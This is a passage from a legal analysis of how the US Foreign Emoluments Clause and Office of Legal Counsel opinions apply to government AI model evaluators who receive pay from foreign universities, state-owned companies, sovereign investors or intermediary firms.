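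OLC began to narrow its position within months. In March 1994 it called its 1991 statement "overbroad". In 1996 it exempted a State Department committee whose unpaid members met occasionally, took no oath and saw no classified information. A year later, in *Applicability of Emoluments Clause to "Representative" Members of Advisory Committees*, OLC exempted people who sit on a committee to present the views of private organisations.

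In its 2005 opinion, OLC went further and concluded, after surveying two centuries of legal authorities, that an office must involve at least some governmental power. The opinion concerned the President's Council on Bioethics, whose 18 members took an oath and received $250 for each day of work but could only give advice. OLC cited, among other examples, a 1935 case in which a New York court held that Fiorello LaGuardia had not lost his post as mayor by joining a federal advisory committee, because the right to recommend is only a right to advise.

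*Application of the Emoluments Clause to a Member of the FBI Director's Advisory Board* (OLC, 2007) applied this reasoning to board members with Top Secret clearances. The board advised the director on using science and technology against terrorists, spies and hackers. Several members had invitations from foreign governments and wanted those governments to pay their travel costs. OLC found that the members held no covered office, because the director could ignore their advice and they had no power over anyone else.

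OLC's *Applicability of the Emoluments Clause to Non-Government Members of ACUS (II)* (2010) reversed the 1993 decision and exempted the Conference's outside members. They usually met in full session only twice a year, received no pay and were unlikely to need classified information. OLC now thought it irrelevant that Congress had created the Conference by statute, because foreign influence is no more dangerous in an advisory body that Congress sets up directly than in an equally important one that it authorises an official to set up. OLC accepted that the Conference's recommendations mattered, but it had already exempted other bodies whose work mattered too.

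The American testing centre has influence but no authority. A harsh report from it might drive away a developer's customers, but nobody has a legal duty to act on it. If Congress required models to pass a federal test before release, an official who made the final decision would look much more like the judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and would have a far stronger claim to be an officer.

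### Whether access to secrets should count for more

A foreign government that wants to know about an unreleased model cares what its informant has seen and has little reason to care whether she can issue regulations. From this point of view, OLC is wrong to put authority first, and the 1986 opinion, which emphasizes trust and sensitive information, fits the purpose of the Clause better. The objection is particularly relevant to AI evaluators, since a leak is the main danger if the state paying them has no stake in a test result.

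OLC once gave this argument some support, saying in 2005 that it was "at least arguable" that controlling and safeguarding classified information amounted to governmental authority. It drew a comparison with an 1867 case in which the Supreme Court treated a Treasury clerk in Boston who looked after public money as a public officer.

Two years later, in the opinion on the FBI board, OLC rejected the argument for people who merely see secrets. The board's members could not declassify, alter or distribute the information they received. They only had to keep it secret, as any employee or contractor with access must. OLC also now thought that the clerk in the Treasury case had been an officer because he had a lawful appointment, pay fixed by law and continuing duties, not because he looked after the money. Cusick (2007), in *New OLC Opinion on the Emoluments Clause and Service on Advisory Boards*,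 sent the opinion to agency ethics officials on behalf of the Office of Government Ethics.

OLC answered the practical worry by noting that the FBI could consider someone's foreign ties when deciding whether to put him on the board or give him a clearance. That works for classified information, but some of what an AI evaluator learns, such as how to get past a commercial model's safeguards, may be a company's confidential information without being classified, and the clearance process may not protect it. An agency that relies on this answer would have to ask about foreign ties before giving anyone access to a developer's secrets, whether or not the job requires a clearance.

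The ruling also leaves room for exceptions. An evaluator who decides which findings to classify or publish has some control over secrets, which the board's members lacked. OLC set aside two older opinions in which access to secrets had counted in favour of coverage, because those opinions concerned full-time employees, not part-time advisers.

### Five evaluators under both approaches

The answers below are analogies from OLC's opinions on other kinds of work.

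| Evaluator | Officers-only approach | Multi-factor approach |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time engineer at the American testing centre | Probably no covered office | Probably a covered office |
| Professor who tests unreleased models 60 days a year and has a clearance | Almost certainly no covered office | Uncertain |
| IPA secondee on loan from a university | Probably no covered office, unless the post carries real legal power | Depends on the post; probably a covered office if the secondee runs a team |
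| Advisory board member | No covered office | No covered office |
| Contractor's employee | No covered office | Probably no covered office |

The engineer has a continuing federal position, but her job is to test models and report what she finds. In a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission, the Supreme Court held that powers to make rules and bring lawsuits were significant authority, while powers to investigate and inform were not. Her work resembles investigating and informing. Under the multi-factor approach, her salary and permanent duties weigh heavily in favor of her holding an office, and her lack of legal authority is the main factor against it.

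The closest precedent for the engineer is OLC's 1982 opinion, which applied the Clause to an employee of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who helped assess operating reactors. Like her, he was a full-time federal employee who evaluated a dangerous technology in a field with many secrets. OLC has since abandoned that opinion's suggestion that all federal employees hold covered offices, but it has not overruled the result. The engineer should therefore assume that she needs the consent of Congress before taking a foreign state's money.

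OLC's *Applicability of Emoluments Clause to Employment of Government Employees* (1994) leaves open whether an evaluator could avoid the Emoluments Clause by taking unpaid leave to teach at a foreign public university. OLC decided that case, which came from NASA, on the ground that the Clause does not apply if the university makes hiring decisions independently of the state. That reasoning concerns who is paying, so it doesn't settle whether someone on unpaid leave still holds her office.

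The professor is the hardest case because she falls between Mr. A and the Commerce adviser. She has a clearance and does sensitive work, like Mr. A, but she works part-time and has little authority, like the adviser. Her sixty days a year might be one standing job that she does every Monday and a few extra days, or four unrelated assignments. A standing job would bring her closer to a covered office, as would directing other testers or deciding what goes in the final report. If she only runs tests that someone else designed, the 2016 opinion suggests that she holds no covered office. Since that opinion gives no clear rule for a case like hers, the centre's lawyers would do well to ask OLC before she accepts foreign pay.

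For the IPA secondee, the duties of the post matter more than the source of the salary. OLC regards federal pay as common but not essential to an office, so a secondee paid by his university could still hold one. If he fills a permanent post and supervises federal engineers for two years, two of the weightier factors favor finding that he holds an office. Under the officers-only approach, he would also need significant legal authority. The power to commit the government to important agreements with developers might be enough, but the power only to recommend them would not.

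The advisory board member is the clearest case. Like the members of the FBI board, he holds no covered office if he only advises, even though he can see Top Secret information. That could change if the centre let its board choose which models to test or how to spend the budget.

A contractor's employee normally has no federal position. OLC accepts that private people can help carry out a federal programme without becoming officers, as long as a federal agency supervises them. The multi-factor approach probably leads to the same result, because the Clause still requires an office "under" the United States. In 1828, for example, a Pennsylvania court held that a printer whom the Secretary of State had selected to print congressional reports did not hold such an office.

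A nominally private organisation can still count as part of the government. The Supreme Court has treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, despite a statute that said it was not a government agency, because the government had created it and controlled its board. A testing company that the government set up and controlled in the same way could also count. An ordinary contractor's employee, however, could work beside a full-time government engineer, test the same unreleased model and take a foreign state's salary without the consent of Congress, unless her contract or security clearance prevented it.

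## When a university, fund or company counts as a foreign state

An evaluator who holds a covered office needs the consent of Congress only for pay from a "King, Prince, or foreign State". A fee from a foreign embassy plainly counts, but AI experts seldom work for embassies. They work for universities, research institutes, investment funds and companies, and foreign governments have founded, financed or bought shares in many of these.

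The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) presumes that a foreign public university is part of the foreign state unless someone can show that the university makes the decision at issue, such as hiring a professor, independently of the government. For a company, OLC mainly considers whether a foreign government owns or controls it.

### Two NASA scientists at the University of Victoria

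OLC settled on this presumption in its March 1994 opinion for NASA. Inez Fung and James Bishop, who worked on global ecology at the agency's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, wanted to take unpaid leave to teach at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. The university would pay Fung $85,000 and Bishop $70,000.

The provincial government had considerable formal power over the university. It appointed eight of the 15 members of the board, which managed the university's money and business, and it could dismiss those eight at any time. The university also needed the government's approval to sell property. But two of the eight had to be people the alumni association had nominated, so the government could freely choose only six. A separate senate of deans, professors, students and others ran academic matters, and the government appointed four of its members. The board could block some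 of the senate's decisions, such as creating a new department or chair.

NASA argued that the university largely governed itself. OLC left that general question open and considered only whether the province had a say in hiring professors, relying mainly on two 1990 decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada.

Those cases were about whether universities could make their staff retire at a fixed age. That depended on whether Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which restricts the government, also applied to universities. In both cases, the court held that it did not apply to the retirement rules. In the case from British Columbia, three of the seven judges distinguished "ultimate or extraordinary control", such as the power to dismiss board members or stop the sale of a campus, from "routine or regular control", such as helping decide who teaches chemistry. The three judges thought British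 Columbia might have ultimate control of its universities, but this was not enough to make the Charter apply.

The lead opinion in the other case, from Ontario, said more emphatically that universities would strenuously resist any attempt to influence whom they appointed or dismissed, and that "these are not government decisions". Even a dissenting judge who considered the University of British Columbia part of the government accepted that the government did not control the retirement policy or matters of academic freedom.

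OLC acknowledged that Canadian judges could not determine the meaning of the US Constitution, but it called their rulings "compelling evidence" of independence. It told NASA that the two scientists could take the jobs.

The university won this exemption only for decisions about employing its faculty. If the province chose an American evaluator to advise it on AI policy and asked the university to put her on its payroll, the Canadian rulings would not help her, because the province would have made the decision.

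Fung and Bishop also had better evidence than most evaluators will have. Canada's highest court had recently examined how much power the provincial government had over universities under the statute that governed their future employer. Most evaluators will have only a university's charter and a letter from its lawyers. A government can also influence hiring without taking part in it, for instance by hinting that it will cut the university's budget if the university appoints a critic. The Canadian judges said that universities would resist such pressure, but they were describing Canada, and an evaluator with an offer from another country would have to show something similar there.

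### The $150 thesis fee

OLC had taken a different approach eight years earlier. The University of New South Wales, in Australia, had offered a NASA scientist $150 to review a doctoral thesis. Samuel Alito, then a senior OLC lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the reply, *Emoluments Clause Questions Raised by NASA Scientist's Proposed Consulting Arrangement* (1986).

The Australian university had closer formal ties to government than Victoria did. The federal government provided all its money. Of the 44 members of its governing council, two sat in the state government and the state's education minister appointed another 21, so officials and their appointees held a bare majority. But Alito found that the council ran the university independently of the state, and he thought it unclear whether such a university was a "foreign State".

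Alito therefore asked whether the arrangement itself gave an opening for "corruption and foreign influence". The head of an academic department had sent the invitation. The fee was the department's usual rate and apparently came from its own funds. The scientist would read the thesis at home, in his own time, and would probably never meet a university official. Alito concluded that the scientist could accept.

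In 1994 OLC admitted that its opinions on universities had "not been a seamless web". On other occasions, including one in 1992 about an American government lawyer and the East China Institute of Politics and Law, it had applied the Clause to foreign public universities without considering whether there was a risk of corruption. The presumption was meant to resolve this inconsistency. OLC did not say that Alito had reached the wrong result, and the thesis fee would probably pass the newer test too, because the council had full power over appointments and an academic had picked the reviewer.

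The two approaches lead to different results when the sum is large. Suppose a foreign university's computer science department offers an evaluator a chair at $300,000 a year, and the government has no part in the choice. Under the 1994 test she may accept, because the size of the salary is irrelevant. Alito's approach would count both the salary and the years she would spend among the university's officials. His approach is better at catching financial dependence but much less predictable, because ethics lawyers can usually find out who made an appointment but could easily disagree about how much money creates an opening for corruption.

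### Whether only sovereign acts should count

Some lawyers would exempt most academic pay. Gerald Schatz (1993), in *Legal Developments*, argued that the Clause covers only what foreign governments do "in their sovereign capacity". In a passage that OLC quoted, he wrote that it deals with officials who have a conflict of interest with a foreign sovereign, and that it should not automatically disqualify an academic whose salary comes from a foreign government "with which the officer does not deal". On this view, a professor at a state university in Singapore could test American models for the US government, as long as her government work didn't involve Singapore.

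OLC rejected the argument, mainly because the Clause's wording has no exception for states acting as educators. If the result is too harsh, Congress can consent to the payment. Congress had already consented to some educational scholarships, which OLC took as a sign that Congress thought the Clause covered other paid academic work.

OLC also doubted that payments from foreign universities were harmless, because governments often fund universities heavily and the research may serve a government's scientific or defence agencies. An official who takes a salary from such a university could have divided loyalties even without any contact with diplomats.

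OLC also disputed a related argument that the Clause covers only what governments did in 1787, which assumes that higher education was not among those activities. It replied that the founders had considered a national university. The Constitutional Convention rejected a proposal to let Congress create one, but only because the delegates thought Congress already had that power, and George Washington raised the idea in his first and last annual addresses.

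For AI evaluators, I find OLC's position more convincing, mainly because Schatz's exemption depends on knowing which governments an official deals with. That is easy for a trade negotiator, but an evaluator who studies how a model's safeguards fail deals with no foreign government, even though dozens of governments would like to know what she has learned. Schatz was right that the Clause could exclude many harmless academics, but OLC's test already allows most of them to serve if their universities choose their own staff.

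### A Gulf university and a British one

OLC appears to have published no opinion on either of the next two cases, so the answers are analogies from Victoria.

Suppose a Gulf state founded a university to build up its national AI industry, and the university offers an American evaluator a summer post. The presumption applies, and the university's purpose strengthens OLC's worry about links between research and government missions. To rebut the presumption, the evaluator would have to find out who appoints the trustees, whether anyone outside the university approves senior appointments, and who can dismiss a professor. A court ruling would help her, as would a record of the university hiring someone the government disliked, though a young university may not have one.

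Her case also depends on how the university recruited her. She has a fair case if a committee of professors chose her from a list of applicants, but almost none if the university's president offered her the post after a minister suggested her name, even if the university hires its other staff without interference.

A lawyer would first ask whether a British university is a public institution. OLC has not defined the term precisely, though Alito treated the University of New South Wales as "clearly" public because of its funding and the make-up of its council. If the British university is public, the same presumption applies to it. Britain's friendship with the United States makes no difference, since the presumption also applies to public universities in Canada and Australia, which are close allies too.

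Public funding alone would not defeat the evaluator's case. If academics chose her and no minister could overrule them, she would be in much the same position as Fung and Bishop. Her case would be weaker if the defence ministry paid for the post and one of its officials sat on the selection panel.

### State-owned companies

Some members of the Administrative Conference had clients that foreign governments owned or controlled. The Conference suggested to OLC that such companies were merely doing business and should not count as foreign states. OLC disagreed in its 1993 opinion, concluding that companies owned or controlled by a foreign government generally fall within the Clause.

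OLC reasoned that a government's ownership or control of a company can make that company its agent, and that governments typically select the boards of such companies. It wanted to guard against payments from companies that were agents of foreign states or "susceptible of becoming" agents. OLC acknowledged that the 1966 law on foreign gifts does not expressly include state-owned companies in its definition of a foreign government, but it did not assume that the Constitution's definition was the same.

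OLC's 2010 reversal on the Conference did not change this conclusion, because OLC said it was reconsidering only whether the Conference's outside members held a covered office. So if a full-time evaluator writes reports in the evenings for a consultancy wholly owned by a foreign government, OLC would probably treat her fees as that government's money, even if the consultancy competes for ordinary commercial work and pays the market rate.

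The 1993 and 1994 opinions are somewhat hard to reconcile. In 1993, OLC treated a company's potential to become a government's agent as a reason to apply the Clause. Four months later, it exempted a university even though the province appointed most of its board. One explanation is that universities have a tradition of academic freedom that companies lack. Another is that the 1993 rule holds only "in general", which would let a state-owned company show that it chooses its consultants independently.

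Two opinions about prizes give the second explanation some support, because OLC also looked for independence in bodies other than universities. In *President's Receipt of the Nobel Peace Prize* (2009), it decided that the Norwegian Nobel Committee was not a foreign state, so Barack Obama could accept the prize. OLC noted that two committee members appeared to have served in Norway's parliament during much of the selection, but also that the private Nobel Foundation funded the prize, paid the committee's members and owned the building where they met.

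A year later, in *NOAA Employee's Receipt of the Göteborg Award for Sustainable Development* (2010), OLC let an employee of the US ocean and weather agency accept a Swedish environmental prize with links to the city of Göteborg. The main question was whether the jury that picked the winner was "sufficiently independent" of the city government. A jury that awards a prize once a year is very different from a company whose owner can replace its managers, so an evaluator should not rely on these opinions without asking OLC.

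In *Emoluments Clause and World Bank* (2001), OLC said that an international organisation in which the United States participates is not a foreign state under the Clause. An evaluator could therefore take a contract from the World Bank, even though many of its members are foreign governments.

### What would have settled the Saudi case

The Commerce Department adviser in the 2016 opinion wanted to consult for the King Abdullah City for Atomic and Renewable Energy (KA-CARE). OLC did not decide whether KA-CARE was part of the Saudi state, but it described the organisation in enough detail to compare it with Victoria.

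| | University of Victoria (1994) | KA-CARE (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A provincial statute | A royal decree, which made it an independent legal entity |
| Governing body | A board of 15, with eight government appointees, two of them nominated by alumni | A "supreme council" composed largely of high-ranking officials |
| Day-to-day leadership | OLC did not rely on it | A president and two vice presidents, all appointed by royal decree |
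| Evidence about hiring | Two rulings of the Supreme Court of Canada | None in the opinion |

The Saudi government also provided a substantial part of KA-CARE's money. The Commerce Department reported that the three executives were not government officials under Saudi law, but this is weak evidence of independence. A royal decree gave them their jobs, and a person can do what a government wants without being one of its officials. KA-CARE's status as a separate legal entity is also weak evidence, since most state-owned companies are separate legal entities too.

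Evidence of who chose the consultants would have been more useful. If the president could sign a consulting contract without asking the council, and had done so many times, the adviser could have argued that the state had only ultimate control. But the council had the power to "take all necessary decisions", so the adviser would also have needed to show that it did not intervene in such contracts. And because the president owed his post to the king, OLC might have treated even a consultant the president chose himself as the state's choice.

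OLC had already told the National Archives, in *Applicability of Emoluments Clause to Proposed Service of Government Employee* (1987), that an employee could not join a commission of historians studying the wartime record of Kurt Waldheim, Austria's president. The work was scholarly, but the Austrian government had created the commission and paid for it. KA-CARE had a similar origin and an even closer link to officials, so if OLC had needed to decide, it would probably have called KA-CARE an instrumentality of the Saudi state. An evaluator with an offer from a national AI institute that a foreign ruler set up by decree can expect the same answer unless she has good evidence about who does the hiring.

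### AI developers with sovereign investors

Several foreign states now own parts of the companies whose models American evaluators test. Anthropic's investors include sovereign wealth funds (funds that invest a state's money) from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi investor MGX held stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in June 2026.

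MGX itself looks like a foreign state under the 1993 opinion. Abu Dhabi created it specifically to invest in AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). One of its two founders is the sovereign fund Mubadala, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. An evaluator in a covered office who advised MGX on which AI companies to buy would take a serious risk by accepting a fee without Congress's consent.

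Anthropic is different, because a foreign state can own shares in a company without owning or controlling it. MGX invested in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026 and in the previous round. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, so all the investors in that round together bought less than 7% of the company.

They also got little say in how it is run. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, published in October, describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company owned by the seven founders holds that share, so MGX could not outvote them on those matters even if every other shareholder voted with it. An independent trust can elect most of the directors.

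A salary from Anthropic is therefore very unlikely to count as a payment from Abu Dhabi, but the ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would still apply to it.

Other companies could be harder to classify. The Administrative Conference had asked about companies in which foreign governments had "ownership interests", but OLC answered only for those that governments own or control, and it named no percentage. A fund with 30% of the shares and the right to veto a new chief executive might have control in practice. A fund with fewer shares might too, if the developer could not pay for its next data centre without it. Holdings also change, particularly once shares trade publicly. Shares in SpaceX, xAI's parent company, have traded publicly since June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. An ethics lawyer would need the current shareholdings and any agreements that give an investor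 special rights.

Even a small stake can matter apart from the Clause, because it gives a foreign state a reason to want an American model to do well in tests. Suppose an evaluator teaches at a state university in Abu Dhabi and her agency asks her to test a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. If the university chooses its professors with complete independence, OLC would let her keep the salary, but the government would still profit if the model did well. Before assigning the test, her agency should ask which developers that government has invested in.

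## Payments through a firm or university: who chose the expert

A foreign government that wants an American expert's advice can hire an American university or consulting firm, which picks the expert and pays her out of its fee. If the expert is an AI evaluator who holds a covered office, her agency has to decide whether the payment counts as coming from the foreign government that supplied the money or from the university or firm, which doesn't belong to a foreign state.

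When a foreign government pays an expert through a university, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) usually asks who chose her. If the foreign government chose her or had to approve her, the pay counts as coming from that government, and she needs the consent of Congress. If the university chose her on its own, the pay counts as coming from the university. OLC developed this test in the 1980s, in opinions about a financial regulator and two nuclear experts, and later reasoned similarly about prizes. It has applied a stricter rule to people who share in a firm's profits.

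### Harvard's consultants in Indonesia

In 1980 James Stone, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, planned to visit Indonesia as a consultant for Harvard University. Harvard had a contract to supply Indonesia's government with expert advisers and would reimburse Stone's expenses from the contract money. As the head of a federal agency, Stone was clearly senior enough for the Foreign Emoluments Clause to cover him.

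The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC)'s *Expense Reimbursement in Connection with Chairman Stone's Trip to Indonesia* (1980) concluded that the reimbursement was not "from" a foreign government, and that Stone could accept it. If Indonesia had paid for the trip directly, OLC would ordinarily have called the payment a present or an emolument.

OLC knew of no earlier opinion or commentary on payments through an intermediary, so it looked at how Harvard ran the project. Clark quotes the opinion in *The Lawyers Who Mistook a President for Their Client*, a 2019 study of more than fifty Justice Department opinions on the Clause. Harvard had "complete discretion in the selection" of consultants. The contract gave Indonesia no veto, and Indonesia had "never sought to influence" Harvard's choices in the years the arrangement had run.

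When OLC returned to the case in 2010, it noted that Indonesia was paying for most or all of the project. OLC therefore doesn't treat money as a foreign government's just because it can be traced back to that government.

Stone was only getting his expenses back. OLC's later opinions describe the 1980 decision as also covering consultants' pay, so an evaluator who hopes to earn a large fee has to rely on those descriptions as much as on Stone's case.

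### The engineer and the Mexican reactor

Two years later, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to spend seven to ten days of his leave reviewing the design of a nuclear power plant in Mexico. The Mexican government was building the plant through its Federal Electrical Commission. A small American consulting firm would hold the contract and pay him from what it received.

The engineer already knew the plant because the US government had lent him to the project for a year, through the State Department and the International Atomic Energy Agency. When he and some colleagues later circulated a proposal to work as consultants, Mexico's government opened discussions with him personally, and the firm handled the negotiations after that.

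The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the Emoluments Clause of the Constitution* (1982) accepted that the firm was genuine. The firm had three other engineers, all in unrelated fields, and would keep part of the fee. Nobody had set it up to win this contract or to shield the expert from the Mexican government. But it had no other nuclear contracts and was relying entirely on his experience to win this one.

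OLC concluded that Mexico appeared to have picked the firm mainly because the firm would use this engineer. In its view, "ultimate control, including selection of personnel" stayed with the Mexican government, so he could not take the job without Congress's consent.

The firm was legitimate, but that did not change OLC's conclusion, because a firm can have real staff and keep a real share of the profit while its client wants only one person. OLC might have decided differently if the firm had employed many reactor engineers, won the contract on their collective record, and assigned him because he was available.

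The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already decided that its own conflict-of-interest rules allowed the job. It decided the same about the consultant in the 1986 case, whom OLC also told to decline. An evaluator whose ethics office approves a second job under the agency's ordinary rules should therefore ask separately whether the Clause allows it.

### Taiwan's approval of Mr. A

An American company would have paid Mr. A, the part-time nuclear consultant, with money from its contract with Taiwan's government. The government had to approve him before he could work on the contract.

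Almost all of the 1986 opinion is about whether Mr. A held a covered office. OLC addressed the source of the money in one sentence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already recognised that earlier opinions seemed to rule out the arrangement if he held such an office, and OLC agreed, citing the Mexican case. OLC described the job as "the Taiwanese government's offer of employment", although an American company was going to employ him.

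In a table comparing the three cases, Clark records that Taiwan selected Mr. A. The opinion doesn't go that far. Taiwan's officials had to approve him, but the company may have found him and put his name forward. OLC treated the need for approval as enough, but it never explained why because nobody had argued the point.

This is probably because a government that can reject candidates until it gets the one it wants is effectively choosing. But a government that only checks a consultant's passport and criminal record also "approves" him, and the 1986 opinion does not distinguish that kind of check from a real choice.

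### How much each fact counts

A lawyer advising an evaluator would start with the contract between the firm and the foreign government. A clause that lets that government name or approve the consultant counts against the evaluator, but the absence of one doesn't clear her. OLC mentioned no such clause in the Mexican case. It inferred Mexico's control from the circumstances, mainly that the firm had nobody else who could do the work.

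Mexico approached the engineer personally, which supports the same conclusion, though OLC reported this without saying how much it mattered. Mexico was responding to an advertisement by the engineer and his colleagues, but that did not protect him. An evaluator who advertises that she is available for consulting should not expect it to protect her either.

OLC also noted that Mexico had selected him partly for what he had learned as a US official working on the same project. This is awkward for government AI evaluators, because a foreign ministry that wants advice on testing models will often want someone who has tested them for a government. An evaluator can't easily show that her official experience played no part in the client's choice.

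The source of the money settles very little, since Stone's expenses and the engineer's pay would both have come from a foreign treasury, but only Stone could accept. Past practice counts for more because it shows how the parties behave when they are not under legal scrutiny. Harvard could point to years in which Indonesia had not interfered in the choice of consultants, while OLC mentioned no comparable record for the firm in the Mexican case.

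Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), has also considered who controls the expert after she starts work. OLC described GAO's rulings in a footnote to the 1993 opinion on the Administrative Conference. In one case, an American company employed a retired US military officer under a contract with the Saudi navy (retired officers are still subject to the Clause). GAO decided that he was the navy's employee because the navy could supervise him and end his employment. In another, a retired officer worked for an Israeli government body through an American company that was, in effect, an employment agency.

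OLC wrote that the auditors seemed to apply the same tests as its own lawyers, but the Saudi ruling depends on more than who chose the officer. Suppose a university freely picks an evaluator, then places her for a year under a ministry official who sets her tasks and can send her home. The Indonesian opinion supports her, but the Saudi ruling suggests that she works for the ministry. In the Mexican case, OLC treated the selection of staff as only one part of "ultimate control", so she would be unwise to rely on the university's choice alone.

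### Prizes and independent juries

The prize opinions give more detail on how independent the people choosing must be. OLC let the government scientist accept the Göteborg Award but called the question "close". The city of Göteborg supplied a third of the money, and its officials held three of the four seats on the board of the association that ran the award. The board appointed the seven jurors and, under the association's bylaws, was the "ultimate decisionmaker", which OLC assumed might include the power to veto a winner.

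But none of the jurors was a government official, and neither the board nor the city had interfered with their choices in the award's ten years. OLC considered this record more important than the bylaws. It also said that the larger the share of the money a foreign government provides, the stronger the evidence must be that the government does not control the decision.

The Göteborg opinion is hard to reconcile with Mr. A's case, in which the need for Taiwan's approval was enough to make the money Taiwan's. Two differences are that Taiwan's government itself held the power to approve, while in Göteborg the board of a non-governmental association held it, and that Göteborg had a ten-year record. An evaluator can cite the Göteborg opinion if a foreign ministry has for years approved every consultant her university proposed without looking at the names, but it gives her little support if this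 is the university's first contract with the ministry.

The Nobel Peace Prize appears more closely tied to a foreign government, because Norway's parliament elects the five members of the committee that awards it. OLC was persuaded of the committee's independence partly by its efforts to keep the government out. In 1936 Norway's foreign minister and a former prime minister withdrew from the committee's discussions of Carl von Ossietzky, a German pacifist, so that a prize for him would not look like Norwegian foreign policy. The next year, parliament barred ministers from sitting on the committee.

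OLC also relied on the fact that at least six federal officers had accepted the prize since 1906, apparently without anyone thinking that Congress had to consent. AI consulting has no comparable history, so the Göteborg opinion is the more useful of the two for an evaluator.

In 1983 OLC had reached a different conclusion about an award from West Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation to a scientist at the Naval Research Laboratory. It decided that the foundation was acting as the West German government's agent, because German ministers sat on the committee that chose the winners and the government provided most of the foundation's money. The scientist could still accept the award, worth about $24,000, because Congress had consented to foreign gifts that resemble educational scholarships. A consulting fee would not qualify for that exception.

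An invitation from a private person does not always help. The co-chairman of the Waldheim commission invited the National Archives employee to join, but OLC still said he could not accept, because Austria had created the commission. Harvard, by contrast, existed long before its Indonesian contract. An evaluator should therefore find out whether the intermediary exists independently of the foreign government before she asks how it chooses its experts.

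### Partners who share a firm's profits

The selection test doesn't protect someone who owns part of the firm. In 1993 the Administrative Conference asked OLC about members who were partners in law firms whose clients included foreign governments. These members did no work for the foreign clients and had no dealings with them, but their firms pooled the fees, so each partner's share of the profits included some foreign government money.

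The Conference argued that the money came from the firm, and that a partner should be able to keep it unless he had a personal relationship with the foreign government. OLC admitted that its earlier opinions gave this argument some support, because a partner who never meets a client is not under that client's control. But it gave more weight to the fact that the partner's income depended on how much the foreign government paid, which made the firm "in effect" a conduit. OLC concluded that he could not accept the part of his share that came from the foreign government without the consent of Congress.

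Suppose an AI evaluator owns a tenth of a consultancy, and a contract with a foreign ministry adds $200,000 to the firm's profits. On OLC's reasoning, $20,000 of her share comes from the ministry, even if she has no part in the contract. A colleague on a fixed salary, also uninvolved, is paid the same whether or not the ministry is a client, so his salary doesn't come from the ministry in this sense.

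The distinction between partners and employees is sensible but imprecise. A partner has a lasting reason to keep a foreign client happy, but so does a salaried employee if the client brings in half the firm's revenue. Bonuses and shares fall somewhere in between. OLC was concerned with an "identifiable portion" of the partner's income, so its reasoning closely fits a bonus that the firm calculates from the ministry's fees. That reasoning is a poor fit for a few shares in a large listed company, because a shareholder usually can't tell how much of a dividend came from a foreign government.

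The 2010 reversal on the Conference's members also left this reasoning unchanged, so OLC can still apply it to partners who do hold a covered office.

### Four offers to an AI evaluator

The offers below are hypothetical, and the answers are based on analogies to OLC's opinions about other kinds of work. In each case, a full-time evaluator who holds a covered office would use three weeks of leave to advise a foreign ministry on testing language models. An American university or firm would pay her a fixed fee out of its contract with the ministry.

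| Offer | Closest opinion | Whose money it is |
|---|---|---|
| A university picks her from its own list of experts, and the ministry has no say | Indonesia, 1980 | Probably the university's |
| A firm picks her, but the ministry has to approve her CV | Taiwan, 1986 | Probably the ministry's |
| The ministry hires a firm because she is its only expert on testing AI models | Mexico, 1982 | Almost certainly the ministry's |
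| The ministry gives a firm a shortlist of five names, and the firm picks her | No close match | Probably the ministry's |

The university's offer is the safest now, but if the ministry likes her work, it may ask for her by name the following year. The second fee would then look like the ministry's money, even if the contract and the work were the same.

The offer that depends on her CV might be easy to fix. The ministry presumably wants someone competent, and the firm could promise this in general terms, for instance by guaranteeing that every consultant will have at least five years' experience. If the ministry gave up its right to approve the consultant, and didn't approve her in a private phone call instead, her position would be much closer to Stone's.

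The offer from the firm with one expert is harder to fix. Hiring two more people who test AI models would help only if the ministry would accept one of them in the expert's place. If the ministry would cancel the contract because she fell ill the week before, it was buying her services rather than the firm's.

The shortlist is the most debatable case because the firm makes a real choice and the ministry can't be sure of getting any particular person. The expert could therefore argue that the ministry never chose her. But OLC let Stone accept Harvard's money because Indonesia "neither controls nor even influences" the selection. A government that supplies all the names influences the selection heavily and guarantees that the money will go to someone it had in mind.

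Her argument gets stronger as the list gets longer. If the ministry sent the names of all 300 people who had spoken at a conference on AI testing, it hardly singled her out. Her argument would be stronger still if the ministry sent general criteria instead of names, unless it wrote them so narrowly that only she and two colleagues could meet them.

### How a foreign government could get around the test

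A foreign government can affect the choice of expert without the contract showing it. For example, an official might mention an evaluator's name to a dean over dinner. This would probably count as influence under the 1980 opinion, but OLC and the evaluator might never hear about it.

The official might not need to say anything if the university depends on the government's business. Bates, in *$10 Million Indonesian Project Tops '87 Funding*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that a $10 million contract with Indonesia's government was the largest item in one year of Harvard's spending on projects without federal sponsors. That was several years after Stone's trip, and the contract may not have paid for it. A single large contract also doesn't show that Harvard gave Indonesia the consultants it wanted. But a university with such a client has a reason to guess what the client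 would like, much as the auditors in Gujarat knew what the factories wanted to read.

This makes a record of no government interference harder to interpret, because the university may be independent, or its staff may have learned to make choices that give the government no reason to interfere. The Göteborg opinion suggests one remedy, which is to require stronger evidence of independence when more of the money comes from the foreign government. OLC has not said how that would work for a university whose foreign client is only one of many sources of income.

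A foreign government that wants a particular evaluator could also hire an intermediary that it expects to choose her, such as a university laboratory where she is the obvious candidate. The Mexican opinion partly deals with this, since OLC considered why the government hired that firm. But the facts were extreme, with a single expert whom Mexico had already approached and who had worked on the same plant. OLC did not say how many of those facts its conclusion required, and it admitted that it was "difficult to state what the outer limits" of its 1980 opinion might be.

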